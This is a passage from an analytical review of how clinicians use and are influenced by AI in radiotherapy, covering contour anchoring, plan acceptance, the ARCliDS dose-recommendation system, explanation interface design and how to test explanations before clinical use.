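Dose calculations don't settle which contour is right. For one patient, the researchers applied a plan made for the reference contour to the corrected AI contour and the hand-drawn one. The AI contour matched the reference less well but appeared to be better covered, with 95% of the target receiving at least 65.1 Gy, compared with 62.0 Gy for the hand-drawn contour. The AI contour had left out part of the prostate, and a smaller target is easier to cover. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the department's criteria. That is only weak reassurance, because a plan can fully cover a contour that is wrong.

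A study without a reference contour can't detect this kind of loss. The systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (2026) includes a 2023 study by Hoque and colleagues in which two oncologists corrected AI contours for 20 prostate patients. That study had no reference contour, so it could show whether the oncologists agreed more but not whether their contours were accurate.

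### How much of a draft's error remains

Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgement to stay close to its starting point. To measure it in contouring, researchers need a right answer for at least part of the outline. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) obtained one for bladder cancer in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. They took pairs of scans from the same treatment session, the first with an approved target contour. They lined up the two scans near landmarks, such as the edge of the pubic bone, and copied the approved contour onto the second scan in those areas. The copied sections showed where the approved target should lie on the second scan, although that target could itself have been wrong.

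Thirteen physicians then corrected draft contours on the second scan, with the first scan beside it. Two drafting methods reshaped the approved contour to fit the new anatomy, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and a third copied the approved contour unchanged. Each physician saw the same ten cases in three sessions, with a different draft each time, and did not know which method had produced it.

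The researchers examined 13 places where the two reshaped drafts were more than 5 mm apart. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the draft that started further from the right answer was still further away after the same physician had corrected both. On average, about 70% of a draft's error remained, so an edge 10 mm out would still be about 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it. Physicians with less than two years' contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points more than the others.

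The difficulty of the scans can't fully explain this, because each physician reached different answers on the same scan depending on the draft. The physicians made larger corrections to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they often saw that something was wrong but moved the line too little. The 70% may not apply to ordinary contours, since the researchers chose places where the drafts disagreed.

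A consensus of the physicians' corrected contours still contained about 62% of the draft's error. A department that used such a consensus to test its software, or to train the next version, would treat some of the software's mistakes as correct.

An older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* (2022), found no sign of bias. Four oncologists accepted or rejected hand-drawn contours and corrected automatic ones for 96 structures. They accepted only the corrected contour in eight cases and only the hand-drawn one in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But oncologists can accept a contour whose edge is still several millimetres too close to the automatic draft, so a test of acceptability could miss bias of that size.

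An aid to contour editing should therefore make it easier to move away from the draft. If two drafts are 5 mm apart, at least one must be at least 2.5 mm from the true edge, whatever either network's uncertainty map shows. Displaying both drafts there would show the reviewer where a mistake must be and provide a second starting point. Guberina and colleagues used these disagreements to choose their test locations but did not show them to the physicians, so it is unknown whether displaying both drafts would reduce anchoring.

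### Planted errors and time saved

Some errors are clear even when there is no agreed ideal contour. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) describes a test where researchers planted errors in an automated contouring and planning process. Four of five radiation therapists caught every problem with the CT scans. The fifth named all the errors aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway. At the contour stage, the first physicist found half of the errors. After a software fault forced the researchers to restart with fewer patients, none of the physicists noticed that some CT slices were missing.

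Showing reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026) tested reviewers on automated plans in which someone had entered the wrong safety margin around the target. Putting the margin size in the structure's name did not help reviewers detect the error, and they often flagged correct plans. The researchers recommend making the error less likely to occur. That is sensible for margins, because software can compare the number entered with the department's usual one. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) lists making users aware of the AI's reasoning as a possible way to prevent automation bias, but the margin experiment suggests that users may not use the information they are shown.

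Time saved on contouring is also hard to judge without a standard of quality. If reviewers leave most of a serious error in place, they save part of that time by skipping corrections they should have made. A fair comparison would record both the time taken and the distance from a reference for the same contours.

### Accepting plans for real patients

Planning studies often count how many automatic plans clinicians accept. In a 2021 study, McIntosh and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared machine-learned and human plans for prostate cancer. Clinicians considered 89% of the machine-learned plans acceptable and chose the machine-learned plan over the human one in 72% of comparisons, according to the University of Toronto's Temerty Faculty of Medicine (2021). The whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

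The 72% combines a simulation, in which physicians judged plans that would not affect anyone's treatment, with a second phase in which they chose plans for patients they were about to treat. Hospital Healthcare reports that the share of machine-learned plans they chose fell from 83% in the simulation to 61% in real use, and that the researchers could not fully explain the drop.

Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* presents the fall in acceptance as a question of trust. Physicians may have been more reluctant to rely on a machine for a real patient, which would suggest under-reliance. They may also have examined the plans more carefully and found faults they had missed in the simulation, or known things about their own patients that the plan did not take into account. Either would suggest better judgement. With no agreed best plan, the acceptance rates can't distinguish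 between these explanations, but they do show that a simulation can overestimate how often clinicians will use a system.

Later studies have mostly reported that automatic plans are comparable to human ones. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025) found that plans made with one click fell within the range of variation between investigators. Falling within that range is a reasonable minimum standard, but if the range includes poor plans, a poor automatic plan can also meet it.

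Plans judged "acceptable" can also still need a lot of work. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* (2024), which covers treatment with radioactive sources placed inside the body, cites a 2021 system by Aleef and colleagues whose plans were acceptable in 90% of cases. That figure includes 60% that needed minor changes and 30% that needed major ones. An earlier system by Nicolae and colleagues cut planning time from 43 minutes to 2.4, and its plans needed changes about as often as human plans did. This is better evidence that a system saves time, although it comes from only 41 patients.

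Jafar and Jia propose training software on the plans each physician has approved, so that it favours plans the physician is likely to approve. This could save several rounds of revision. But, as they point out, physicians sometimes approve poor plans unknowingly. Software trained on those approvals could learn to produce more poor plans. Physicians would accept more of the software's plans whether or not patients did better.

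### Changing the dose during treatment

In response-adaptive radiotherapy, clinicians change the dose partway through treatment based on how the tumour and the patient have responded. The approach is still experimental, and clinicians have even less of a standard for judging these decisions than for judging contours. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes software that recommends the new dose per session.

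ARCliDS has two parts. The first uses 13 measurements per patient, such as tumour size and proteins in the blood, to predict the probabilities of tumour control and of complications at each possible dose. The second learns by trial and error which dose scores highest on those predictions. The researchers had complete data for only 67 patients with lung cancer and 71 with liver cancer, so they generated 10,000 artificial patients to train the second part. The AUCs of the outcome predictions averaged between 0.68 and 0.79, but varied widely with how the researchers split the data. For tumour control in liver cancer, for example, the average was 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.27.

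The researchers had no correct dose to compare the recommendations with, so they judged them by patients' outcomes. Any dose higher than the one actually given counted as good if the tumour had come back without a complication, and any lower dose counted as good if the patient had suffered a complication. By this rule, ARCliDS improved on 74% of the bad decisions for lung cancer and 30% for liver cancer. The rule depends only on the direction of the change, so a recommendation could count as an improvement even if it was far too high, or if it lowered the dose for a patient who had a complication but whose tumour had also come back.

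In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 physicians and residents from two US cancer centres to see how clinicians would use the system. Nine assessed eight lung cancer patients each, and eight assessed nine liver cancer patients each. Four people assessed both groups, and each disease had 72 decisions in total.

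For the lung patients, the standard treatment was 30 sessions of 2 Gy, and the clinicians could choose between 1.5 and 4 Gy per session for the last part. For the liver patients, it was five sessions of 10 Gy, and they could choose between 1 and 15 Gy for the last two. They first saw the patient's details, treatment plan and scans, chose a dose and rated their confidence. ARCliDS then displayed:

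- its recommended dose, with the uncertainty across five versions of the model;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities of tumour control and complications across the whole range of doses, also with uncertainty;
- charts showing where the patient's measurements fell among those of other patients.

The clinicians then chose a dose again and answered questions about whether they trusted the recommendation.

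### What the clinicians did with the advice

Clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung doses (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver doses (47%). Most comparisons showed no significant overall shift, because some doses went up and others went down. Clinicians also differed greatly in how often they changed doses. For lung cancer, two never changed a dose and at least one changed all eight.

Clinicians tended to change their dose more when their first dose was further from the AI's recommendation, with rank correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. This is consistent with AI influence but probably overstates it, because the change and the distance from the recommendation are both measured from the first dose. A clinician who happened to choose an unusually high dose first and a more typical one second would tend to move towards the AI's dose even if they had ignored it.

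The correlations between trust and agreement with the AI were 0.59 and 0.70, partly because the trust score itself included agreement. Two of its five points were for clinicians saying that they agreed with the recommended dose. One of the two clinicians who never changed a lung dose gave the AI full marks for every patient.

Niraula and colleagues report that AI also increased agreement between clinicians. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all clinicians choose the same dose for each patient and close to 0 if the choice hardly depends on the patient. For individual clinicians' doses, it rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver. Agreement was still poor, and the confidence intervals before and after overlapped widely. As with the contours, some increase is expected whenever people move towards the same advice.

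Clinicians were more confident in liver doses closer to the standard 10 Gy, with a correlation of 0.32 before they saw the AI's advice and 0.48 afterwards. For lung cancer, the correlations were small and not significant unless the researchers left out the two clinicians who had never changed a dose. Confidence in a familiar dose is reasonable if trials support it. One of the two clinicians who never changed a dose had little confidence in the recommendations because, they wrote, several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer.

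The researchers conclude that transparency and explainability help clinicians balance their reliance on AI. The experiment can't show this, because it had no group that saw the recommended dose without the plot and charts. Anyone who changed a dose may have responded to the number, the explanation or the chance to think again. The researchers also report no evidence of over-reliance, but without a known right dose they could not have identified wrong advice or measured complementarity.

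The researchers used ARCliDS's own predictions to estimate whether the changes were beneficial. The predicted chance of controlling the tumour without a complication rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points for lung and 0.6 for liver. These gains are tiny even if the predictions are right. The patients also came from the data used to develop ARCliDS, so its predictions would probably be less accurate for new patients.

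### Showing what each dose would gain and cost

An explanation of a single recommendation might show that tumour size and lung dose contributed most to it. An oncologist can't tell from this how a slightly higher dose would help or harm the patient. The explanation can also hide a value judgement, because the best dose depends on how bad a complication is compared with a tumour that grows back.

ARCliDS starts with a simple score, the probability of control multiplied by the probability of no complication:

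$$r = \mathrm{TCP}\,(1-\mathrm{NTCP})$$

For lung cancer, a dose earns 2 points if the chance of tumor control is above 70% and the chance of complications is below 17.2%, which were the goals of the original trial. A dose that misses either goal still earns 1 point if the chance of control is above 50% and the chance of complications is below 50%. The following probabilities are made up.

| Dose per session | Tumour control | Complication | Simple score | Score with added points |
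|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Gy | 60% | 8% | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2.5 Gy | 71% | 15% | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| 3.0 Gy | 78% | 20% | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 3.5 Gy | 81% | 31% | 0.56 | 1.56 |

The best choice is 3.0 Gy on the simple score, but 2.5 Gy with the added points. If the patient's lungs were already failing, an oncologist might consider a complication twice as bad as losing control of the tumour, and the best choice would then be 2.0 Gy, based on the same predictions. An explanation of why the software recommended 2.5 Gy would need to include the trial's goals, but even a complete explanation would not make those goals right for this patient. The oncologist and the patient can use the table to judge that themselves.

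The clinicians' comments suggest that they used the trade-off plot in this way. Some changed the dose because of the predicted outcomes rather than the recommendation. They also checked the plot against what they knew about radiation. In the lung cases, several were concerned that the predicted risk of complications hardly rose with a large increase in dose, a problem that a list of important inputs would not have revealed. The evidence is limited, since the stage with AI advice produced only 25 comments from a handful of people.

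A trade-off display can still mislead if its predictions are wrong. For one liver patient, a clinician noticed that the predicted chance of tumour control was nearly the same at every dose, suggested that the last two sessions might be unnecessary, and lowered the dose from 7 to 4 Gy. This was a sensible reading of the plot, but the treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the data, so the model had very few failures to learn from about how much dose matters. About three quarters of all changes to liver doses were reductions. If the curve was flat because the data contained so few failures, the display could have led clinicians to agree on doses that were too low.

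Sun, Niraula and colleagues (2022) propose a system that simulates the outcomes of the physician's dose and the AI's dose, including the uncertainty in both, and advises the physician to switch only if the AI's dose is significantly better (*Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation*). This puts the burden of proof on the AI, which is reasonable for an experimental treatment. But running more simulations can make even a trivial difference statistically significant, so the physician would learn more from the size of the expected benefit than from whether the difference is significant.

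The uncertainty shown on the plot may not be enough of a warning either. ARCliDS calculates it from differences between five models, so it can miss an error that all five share, such as a falsely flat curve. The display should also show how many patients received doses close to the one being considered, and how many of their tumours came back. An oncologist who saw that the liver curve was based on four failures would have good reason not to use it to justify a lower dose.

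## Designing explanations with the clinicians who will use them

Clinicians who tried ARCliDS after it was built noticed that its predicted risk of lung complications hardly rose with the dose. Designers can get such feedback sooner by showing clinicians a rough version first. Some researchers hope that explanations designed this way will also give a clinician and an AI a common understanding of their work.

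### Whether an explanation creates a shared mental model

A mental model is the knowledge that lets someone describe a thing, explain it and predict what it will do. Team members have a shared mental model when they have a common understanding of the task and of each other's part in it. For example, a physicist and a radiation therapist may both know which shifts in a patient's position can wait until tomorrow, and who will phone the oncologist about the others. Teams with better shared models tend to perform better. In 2023, Heising proposed that explanations could serve as a shared mental model between clinicians and AI in radiotherapy, citing a theoretical review by Andrews and colleagues.

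Heising did not test the proposal, and only half of it looks achievable with current explanations. They can improve the physicist's mental model of the AI, but they don't give the AI a model of the physicist. A network that classifies portal images has no information about what the physicist has already checked, so it will flag a session the same way whether or not somebody has phoned the oncologist.

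A one-sided model can still be valuable if it helps the physicist predict when the AI will be wrong. A department could measure this by showing physicists 50 sessions without the AI's verdicts and asking which 10 it is most likely to misclassify. If the AI misclassifies 10 of the 50, 10 random picks will include 2 of its errors on average. Physicists who have learned something about the AI from its explanations should do clearly better. However, they may learn more simply from seeing many cases.

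### What four people need to know about one treatment session

Heising lists four groups with a stake in comparing the delivered dose with the planned one: radiation oncologists, medical physicists, radiation therapists and AI developers. In a made-up case, the AI flags session 12 of 30 for a patient with lung cancer and reports, with 80% certainty, that the tumour has shrunk.

| | Question to answer | Information that would help |
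|---|---|---|
| Medical physicist | Is the difference in dose real, and what caused it? | The day's cone beam CT beside the planning CT, the portal images, the machine's log files |
| Radiation oncologist | Does the patient need a new plan? | The dose to the tumour, lungs and spinal cord if nothing changes, and the trend over earlier sessions |
| Radiation therapist | Can tomorrow's session go ahead as planned? | A clear instruction, the reason for it and the person to call |
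| Developer | Did the network classify the session for a sound reason? | A faithful map of the image regions it used, and the physicist's verdict |

Of the people who use these explanations, only the developer mainly needs to know why the system produced its output. The others mostly need evidence about the patient, in differing amounts. A portal image can reveal a machine fault that a cone beam CT can't, but it is harder to interpret. The physicist needs both images, but a therapist with a patient waiting may not need either.

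### Five days in Maastricht

Radiotherapy researchers often show software to clinicians only when it is nearly finished, and large changes may then be impossible. Heising and colleagues tried a faster method, called a design sprint, for their error-detection interface at the Maastro clinic. Eight people took part over five consecutive days: academic researchers, clinical physicists, and industry specialists in content or design. Six others, four clinical and two from industry, gave interviews on the first and last days only. One team member, called the decider, made the final decisions.

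On the first day, the team worked to understand the physicist's job, a phase design researchers call "empathise". They mapped the steps of the job and interviewed two physicists and two quality assurance experts. They then voted on a goal: within five years, physicists should be able to detect treatment errors, verify them and find their causes before the patient's next session.

On the second day ("define"), the team sorted the problems it had heard about into ten themes. Each member had one vote for a theme and three for individual problems. The decider chose to focus on how to present information, giving physicists enough to make a decision without overloading them. Making the AI's results verifiable and increasing physicists' confidence in them also received many votes. Other themes included trends over several sessions, the clinical relevance of small deviations and the accuracy of the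 imager, which the AI needs to identify errors properly.

The paper sketches from the third day ("ideate") included a voice assistant and a full three-dimensional picture of the delivered dose. The team chose a simpler sketch, with a short first screen and more detail behind it, because it looked easy to use. The team then added three popular features from other sketches: a certainty score, a heatmap and advice on what to do next.

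On the fourth day ("prototype"), the team built a clickable mock-up with no AI running behind it. The first screen lists treatment sessions, with those containing errors at the top. Each entry shows the patient, the session number, the type of error, the AI's certainty and whether the session passed, failed or needs investigation. Clicking a session shows the predicted size of the error and the images most relevant to it. The dose, portal images and log files are one more click away, and the heatmap appears only on request.

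A decision aid then suggests a next step from a protocol, or shows what the hospital has most often done about that type of error, which may not be what works best. The physicist can assign the task to an oncologist or a therapist, and can correct the AI's classification if it is wrong. Developers would later retrain the network on those corrections, which is the closest the design comes to having the AI learn from the physicist. But if the corrections keep part of the AI's error, as they did in the bladder cancer study, the network may learn some of its own mistakes.

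### The test, and the case in which the AI is wrong

On the last day ("test"), three physicists and one quality assurance expert went through two scenarios. In one, the AI correctly identified an error with high certainty. In the other, it misidentified an error with fairly low certainty. The testers said what they would do in each case and what information they would need, then rated the interface on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave it 6 or 7 for usefulness, 5 to 7 for ease of use and 4 to 6 for trustworthiness. They said they would need to use the system for a while before they could judge its trustworthiness.

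All four noticed a session at the bottom of the list that had passed with low certainty, and said they would investigate it. This is encouraging because errors the AI misses are normally hard to find. But on a busy day the list would be longer and physicists might not reach the bottom, so it would be safer to place uncertain passes near the top.

The testers were willing to accept a session without checking it if it had passed with a high certainty, such as 99%. But they found the scores hard to interpret, and wanted to know how the system calculated them and how low a score should be before they investigated. The scores they were using to decide which sessions to check were made up, because the team had not worked out how to calculate certainty. Heising and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed method for doing this.

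The heatmap was also hard to understand. It lay over a gamma map, which compares the measured portal image with the expected one. For a measured point $m$, the usual calculation searches the expected image for the point $e$ that matches best:

$$\gamma(m) = \min_e \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{distance}(m,e)}{\Delta d}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{dose difference}(m,e)}{\Delta D}\right)^2}$$

The tolerances $\Delta d$ and $\Delta D$ might be 3 mm and 3%. If the best match is 1 mm away and its dose differs by 2%, gamma is about 0.75, and the point passes because gamma is below 1. Gamma combines distance and dose in one number, and the map reduces a whole treatment session to one picture, so colouring part of the map doesn't show whether the cause was in the tumour, the lung or the machine. One proposed solution was to combine the explanation with the patient's anatomy and the dose in three dimensions.

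Only two days after voting for the heatmap, the team learned from the sprint that it was a bad idea. *From black box to white coat*, the thesis that followed, examined counterfactuals instead.

The test can't show whether the interface helps physicists find errors, because the testers only described what they would do and had no other design to compare it with. The images were simulated, and the network's 86.6% accuracy in distinguishing ten types of error came from synthetic data. In the scenario where the AI was wrong, its low certainty also warned the testers. A scenario where the AI was wrong with 99% certainty would have been a harder and more important test, because the testers said they would accept a pass at that certainty without checking it.

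The sprint produced an interface for physicists only, so nobody learned whether an oncologist who received a task through it would have enough information to act. Varian, which manufactures radiotherapy equipment, funded the work through a larger grant and employed four of the twelve authors. A manufacturer can turn a mock-up into a product, but it also has an interest in a favourable result.

### A ventilation interface for doctors and nurses

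Researchers in intensive care arrived at a similar layout. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed a screen for software that will recommend ventilator settings. They first showed future users 17 kinds of explanation in a questionnaire and selected five based only on these users' preferences. The AI's certainty appears beside the recommendation, along with a warning if an input value is highly unusual. A second screen shows which inputs were available, how much each one influenced the recommendation, and simplified rules that approximate the model.

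Four resident doctors and four nurses from a German university hospital discussed the mock-ups in separate groups, partly so that the doctors would not influence the nurses. Both groups liked the first screen. On the second, the doctors chose the most detailed list of inputs, with values and times, while the nurses chose the shortest. Both groups read the chart of important inputs correctly, but the nurses doubted that anyone would use it in daily work, and one doctor asked what consequences to draw from it.

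Their jobs may explain the difference, since nurses monitor patients and adjust settings quickly at the bedside. But the doctors had also taken part in earlier stages of the project, while the nurses were new to the system and received a different introduction. With only four people in each group, individual taste could also have affected the results.

All four doctors wanted to remove the rules, even though future users had selected that type of explanation in the questionnaire. Three found the rules clear and attractive, and the fourth gave no answer. The doctors feared that the rules would make the model look simpler than it is, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn treatment rules that nobody had validated. Those colleagues would then have a clear but wrong mental model of the software. The researchers left the rules out of the nurses' session, so the nurses' view of them is unknown.

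Jung and colleagues conclude that important information should not appear only on the second screen, because nurses will probably not open it. The same precaution makes sense in Maastricht's design, where a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data, for example, belongs on the first list. As in Maastricht, though, users in the ventilation study were judging features that did not exist yet. The team had not decided how the software would detect unusual values.

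### What clinicians prefer and what they accept

Participants in preference studies often favour SHAP bar charts. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about an AI that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. Each saw the same prediction explained with a SHAP chart, with counterfactuals and with a short rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Many liked its quick overview, although seven were at first unsure what its values meant. Six said the counterfactuals could help them work out treatment steps, but Haas and colleagues warn that this use requires care.

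Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. That makes the chart plausible, but the study can't show whether it would help them recognise a wrong prediction, because everyone judged a single prediction. Nine also commented favourably on the information it gave them about the prediction's accuracy, but a SHAP chart contains no measure of accuracy, and its shares add up to the prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

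In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors in Pavia each assessed ten patients with COVID-19. An AI had predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital, and some of its predictions were wrong. Every case came with a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a model that links variables by probabilities). SHAP was again the favourite, but infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of cases and emergency doctors in 44%. The emergency doctors chose the tree in 36% of cases, and one of them said it resembled the flowcharts they use in their head.

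Half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

This doesn't prove that the SHAP charts misled the doctors, because they saw all three explanations together and there was no comparison group without explanations. The correct predictions also came first, which may have built up trust, and "wrong" only meant that the AI disagreed with what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Some of those cases were probably borderline. Still, nobody could have predicted from the doctors' ratings of the explanations that they would accept so many doubtful predictions. Even the two who were sceptical of AI agreed with 90%.

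The simplicity that makes a chart popular can also make clinicians doubt it. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians and found that scores for the importance of each input can seem too simple to believe. The interviewees also wanted to know the model's background, and considered training essential before they used AI at work.

Users' preferences are good evidence about things they can observe, such as whether they can read a display quickly and whether it fits into their work, so the nurses' doubts about the second screen are worth taking seriously. But users can't report errors they didn't notice, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them find errors. Preferences are also unreliable when people choose an explanation before using it, as they did with the ventilation rules and the Maastricht heatmap. A sensible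 department would first find out which displays help staff catch the most errors, then use preference to choose among those that perform about equally well.

### What published guidelines ask for

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and its user. On that view, a model that is transparent to a developer may be opaque to a nurse. Their guideline, called INTRPRT, asks designers to:

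1. specify the clinical task and the users;
2. justify the type of explanation and rate the evidence that it suits those users;
3. show that the model follows this justification;
4. decide how to present the information;
5. report the AI's accuracy;
6. test whether the explanation is correct and whether it achieves its purpose with users.

The evidence in the second step has four levels, based on how well designers understand their users. At level 0, designers have not investigated the users. At level 1 they have consulted users once, for instance in a survey, and at level 2 they rely on public evidence such as clinical guidelines. Level 3 requires repeated rounds of feedback, of which the Maastricht sprint and the ventilation study are early examples. Even a level 3 design needs testing once it is built, because a working system may fail in different ways from a mock-up.

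Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, concentrate on choosing an explanation method. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* lists their criteria as understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Clinical relevance means the explanation addresses the task itself. In Lago and colleagues' example, an explanation for breast density should focus on the dense tissue in the mammogram.

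Informative plausibility is a more demanding criterion than plausibility. The explanation should look right when the AI is right and wrong when it is wrong, so that its appearance helps the clinician judge the output. If the AI is right with probability $p$, and its explanation looks right for a share $g$ of correct outputs and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{explanation looks right}) = \frac{pg}{pg + (1-p)b}$$

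Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and its heatmaps look right for 80% of correct outputs. If they also look right for 80% of wrong outputs, a good-looking map leaves the probability that the output is correct at 90%, so the clinician learns nothing from it. If they look right for only 20% of wrong outputs, a good-looking map raises that probability to 97% and an odd-looking one lowers it to 69%.

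Jin and colleagues evaluated 16 heatmap algorithms against their guidelines, and all failed. A related paper that included a study with clinicians, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), found that the maps did not correctly show how the model had reached its decision or how good the decision was. That fits the later experiment in which the map Jin and Fatehi had chosen did not make neurosurgeons measurably more accurate.

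*FUTURE-AI* (2021) recommends that developers of medical imaging AI discuss explanations with clinicians early in the design and measure whether the explanations are consistent and robust. In radiotherapy, a single output may pass through several professions, so designers also have to decide which of the five purposes an explanation serves, for which task and for whom, before they choose a method. Studies of explainable AI in radiotherapy seldom test explanations with their intended users.

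### Where the guidelines conflict and what supports them

The guidelines agree that developers should consult clinicians and that an attractive explanation may still be false, but they differ on what to do first. INTRPRT starts with users, whereas a 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues starts with technical robustness and then adapts the explanation to the task and the user, according to *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI*.

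Developers can waste effort whether they start with users or with technical tests. The Maastricht team started with users and designed an interface around a certainty score that nobody yet knew how to calculate. If it had started with technical tests, it might have spent months perfecting a heatmap that physicists couldn't interpret. Developers can avoid both problems by showing users mock-ups while testing whether an algorithm can produce the outputs in them.

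The guidelines also differ on explanations that look familiar to doctors. *FUTURE-AI* suggests that explanations can increase trust by highlighting features that doctors already associate with a disease. Lago and colleagues want developers to assess plausibility separately from fidelity, and Jin and colleagues want plausibility to depend on whether the AI is right. The last two positions are safer because trust based on plausibility alone may be unfounded.

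The evidence for the main demands varies considerably.

| Demand | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Involve clinicians from the start | Expert argument, and examples such as the Maastricht heatmap |
| Adapt explanations to the user's role | Interviews and ratings, mostly from small groups |
| Put details on a second screen | Preferences of small groups who saw mock-ups |
| Make explanations faithful | Computer tests show that methods often fail, but a map chosen for its fidelity did not measurably help neurosurgeons |
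| Make plausibility depend on correctness | Computer tests and a clinician study in which heatmaps failed |
| Test explanations with clinicians | Experiments in which explanations that raised confidence or trust did not clearly improve accuracy |

The demand to involve clinicians early is reasonable but has little experimental support. Chen and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of transparent AI for medical images, published between 2012 and 2021. None reported research into users' needs before building the model, and only three tested the result with end users. These counts don't measure how much difference involving clinicians would have made. To measure that, researchers would have to compare explanations designed with and without clinicians, using the same AI and the same cases, and count the errors that clinicians catch with each.

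## Testing an explanation before and after it enters the clinic

Counting the errors that clinicians catch is the most informative test of an explanation, but it is expensive, so cheaper tests should come first. The department also has to check that the explanation keeps working once staff use it in patient care. A sound test therefore has five stages: technical checks on stored scans, simulated use by the intended users, silent running on live cases, supervised use, and monitoring. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* proposes a similar sequence, but moves directly from stored data to a small pilot with clinicians.

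A made-up tool can illustrate the stages. It checks organ contours drafted by AI software, flags any that look wrong, marks the affected slices and gives a reason, such as "the spinal cord contour jumps 5 mm between neighbouring slices".

### What each stage can establish

Technical checks take up little of clinicians' time. Developers run the tool on stored scans with known errors and count how many it flags. They also test whether its reasons are faithful. For instance, if the tool cites a jump in the cord contour, they smooth out the jump and see whether the flag disappears. These checks can't show whether a reviewer who reads the reason will correct the contour.

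In simulated use, reviewers work on copies of past patients' contours. The researchers know where the errors are and decide who sees the explanation, so they can measure its effect. But no patient depends on the result, and clinicians may behave differently when treating real patients, as physicians did in the Toronto study of prostate plans.

During silent running, the tool checks every new patient, but the reviewers don't see its output. The department learns how often the tool raises flags on local scans and whether it finishes before the review starts, but not how it affects reviewers. The flags are also hard to score, because a flag on a contour that the reviewer left alone could be a false alarm or an error the reviewer missed. A second reviewer has to examine such contours, mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which were flagged. This has to happen before treatment starts, because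 the department can't leave a real error in a patient's plan for the sake of a study.

In supervised use, a few trained reviewers work with the tool on real patients while a colleague checks every contour set independently. This stage can reveal practical problems, such as explanations that nobody has time to open. It usually involves too few patients to show that the tool prevents serious errors. If 3.5% of contour sets need major edits, as in the study of eight NHS departments, there will be about seven such sets among 200 patients.

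### A study of the contour-checking tool

The main experiment belongs in the simulated stage. Every reviewer receives AI-drafted contours, and the study compares three conditions:

- no checking tool;
- the tool's flags and marked slices;
- the same flags and marked slices, plus the reasons.

The tool marks the slices in both conditions that include it. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the reasons could come from the marks showing reviewers where to look. The participants should be the people who normally review contours first, including dosimetrists and radiographers.

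The researchers start with contours that at least two clinicians have checked independently, then plant one error in some of the sets. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) lists deliberately introducing errors as a way to test for bias. It also warns that algorithms can make different kinds of errors from people, and that these often have smooth edges and a plausible shape. The planted errors should therefore copy ones the department's own software has made.

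A planner finds out how much a contouring error matters by making a plan from the faulty contours and calculating the dose to the true organ. Suppose the spinal cord contour lies 5 mm too far from the tumour over eight slices. The plan might appear to keep the cord below 45 Gy while the true cord receives 52 Gy. The same shift well away from the beams might not change the dose, so only the first error would count as important.

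The tool then processes the altered sets like any others. It will miss some planted errors and flag some good contours. These cases are essential because they show whether reviewers stop looking where the tool raised no flag, or change a good contour when the tool's explanation persuades them to.

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of important planted errors corrected to within 2 mm of the reference |
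| Right outputs wrongly changed | Share of correct contours moved more than 2 mm from the reference |
| Time | Minutes per set, including time spent on the explanation |
| Dose effect | Extra dose to the true organ, or dose missing from the true target, in a plan made from the reviewed contours |

Noticing an error shouldn't count as catching it, because reviewers may correct it only partly, as in the bladder cancer study. The first two outcomes also have to be judged together, since a reviewer who redraws everything may catch every error while spoiling many good contours. Time can't be judged alone either. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* points out that contouring software is unsafe if it saves time but hides places where the outline misses the target.

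### How many readings the study needs

A reading is one reviewer's check of one contour set. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors in one condition and 60% in another. For separate groups of readings, the usual approximation for the number of faulty sets needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$
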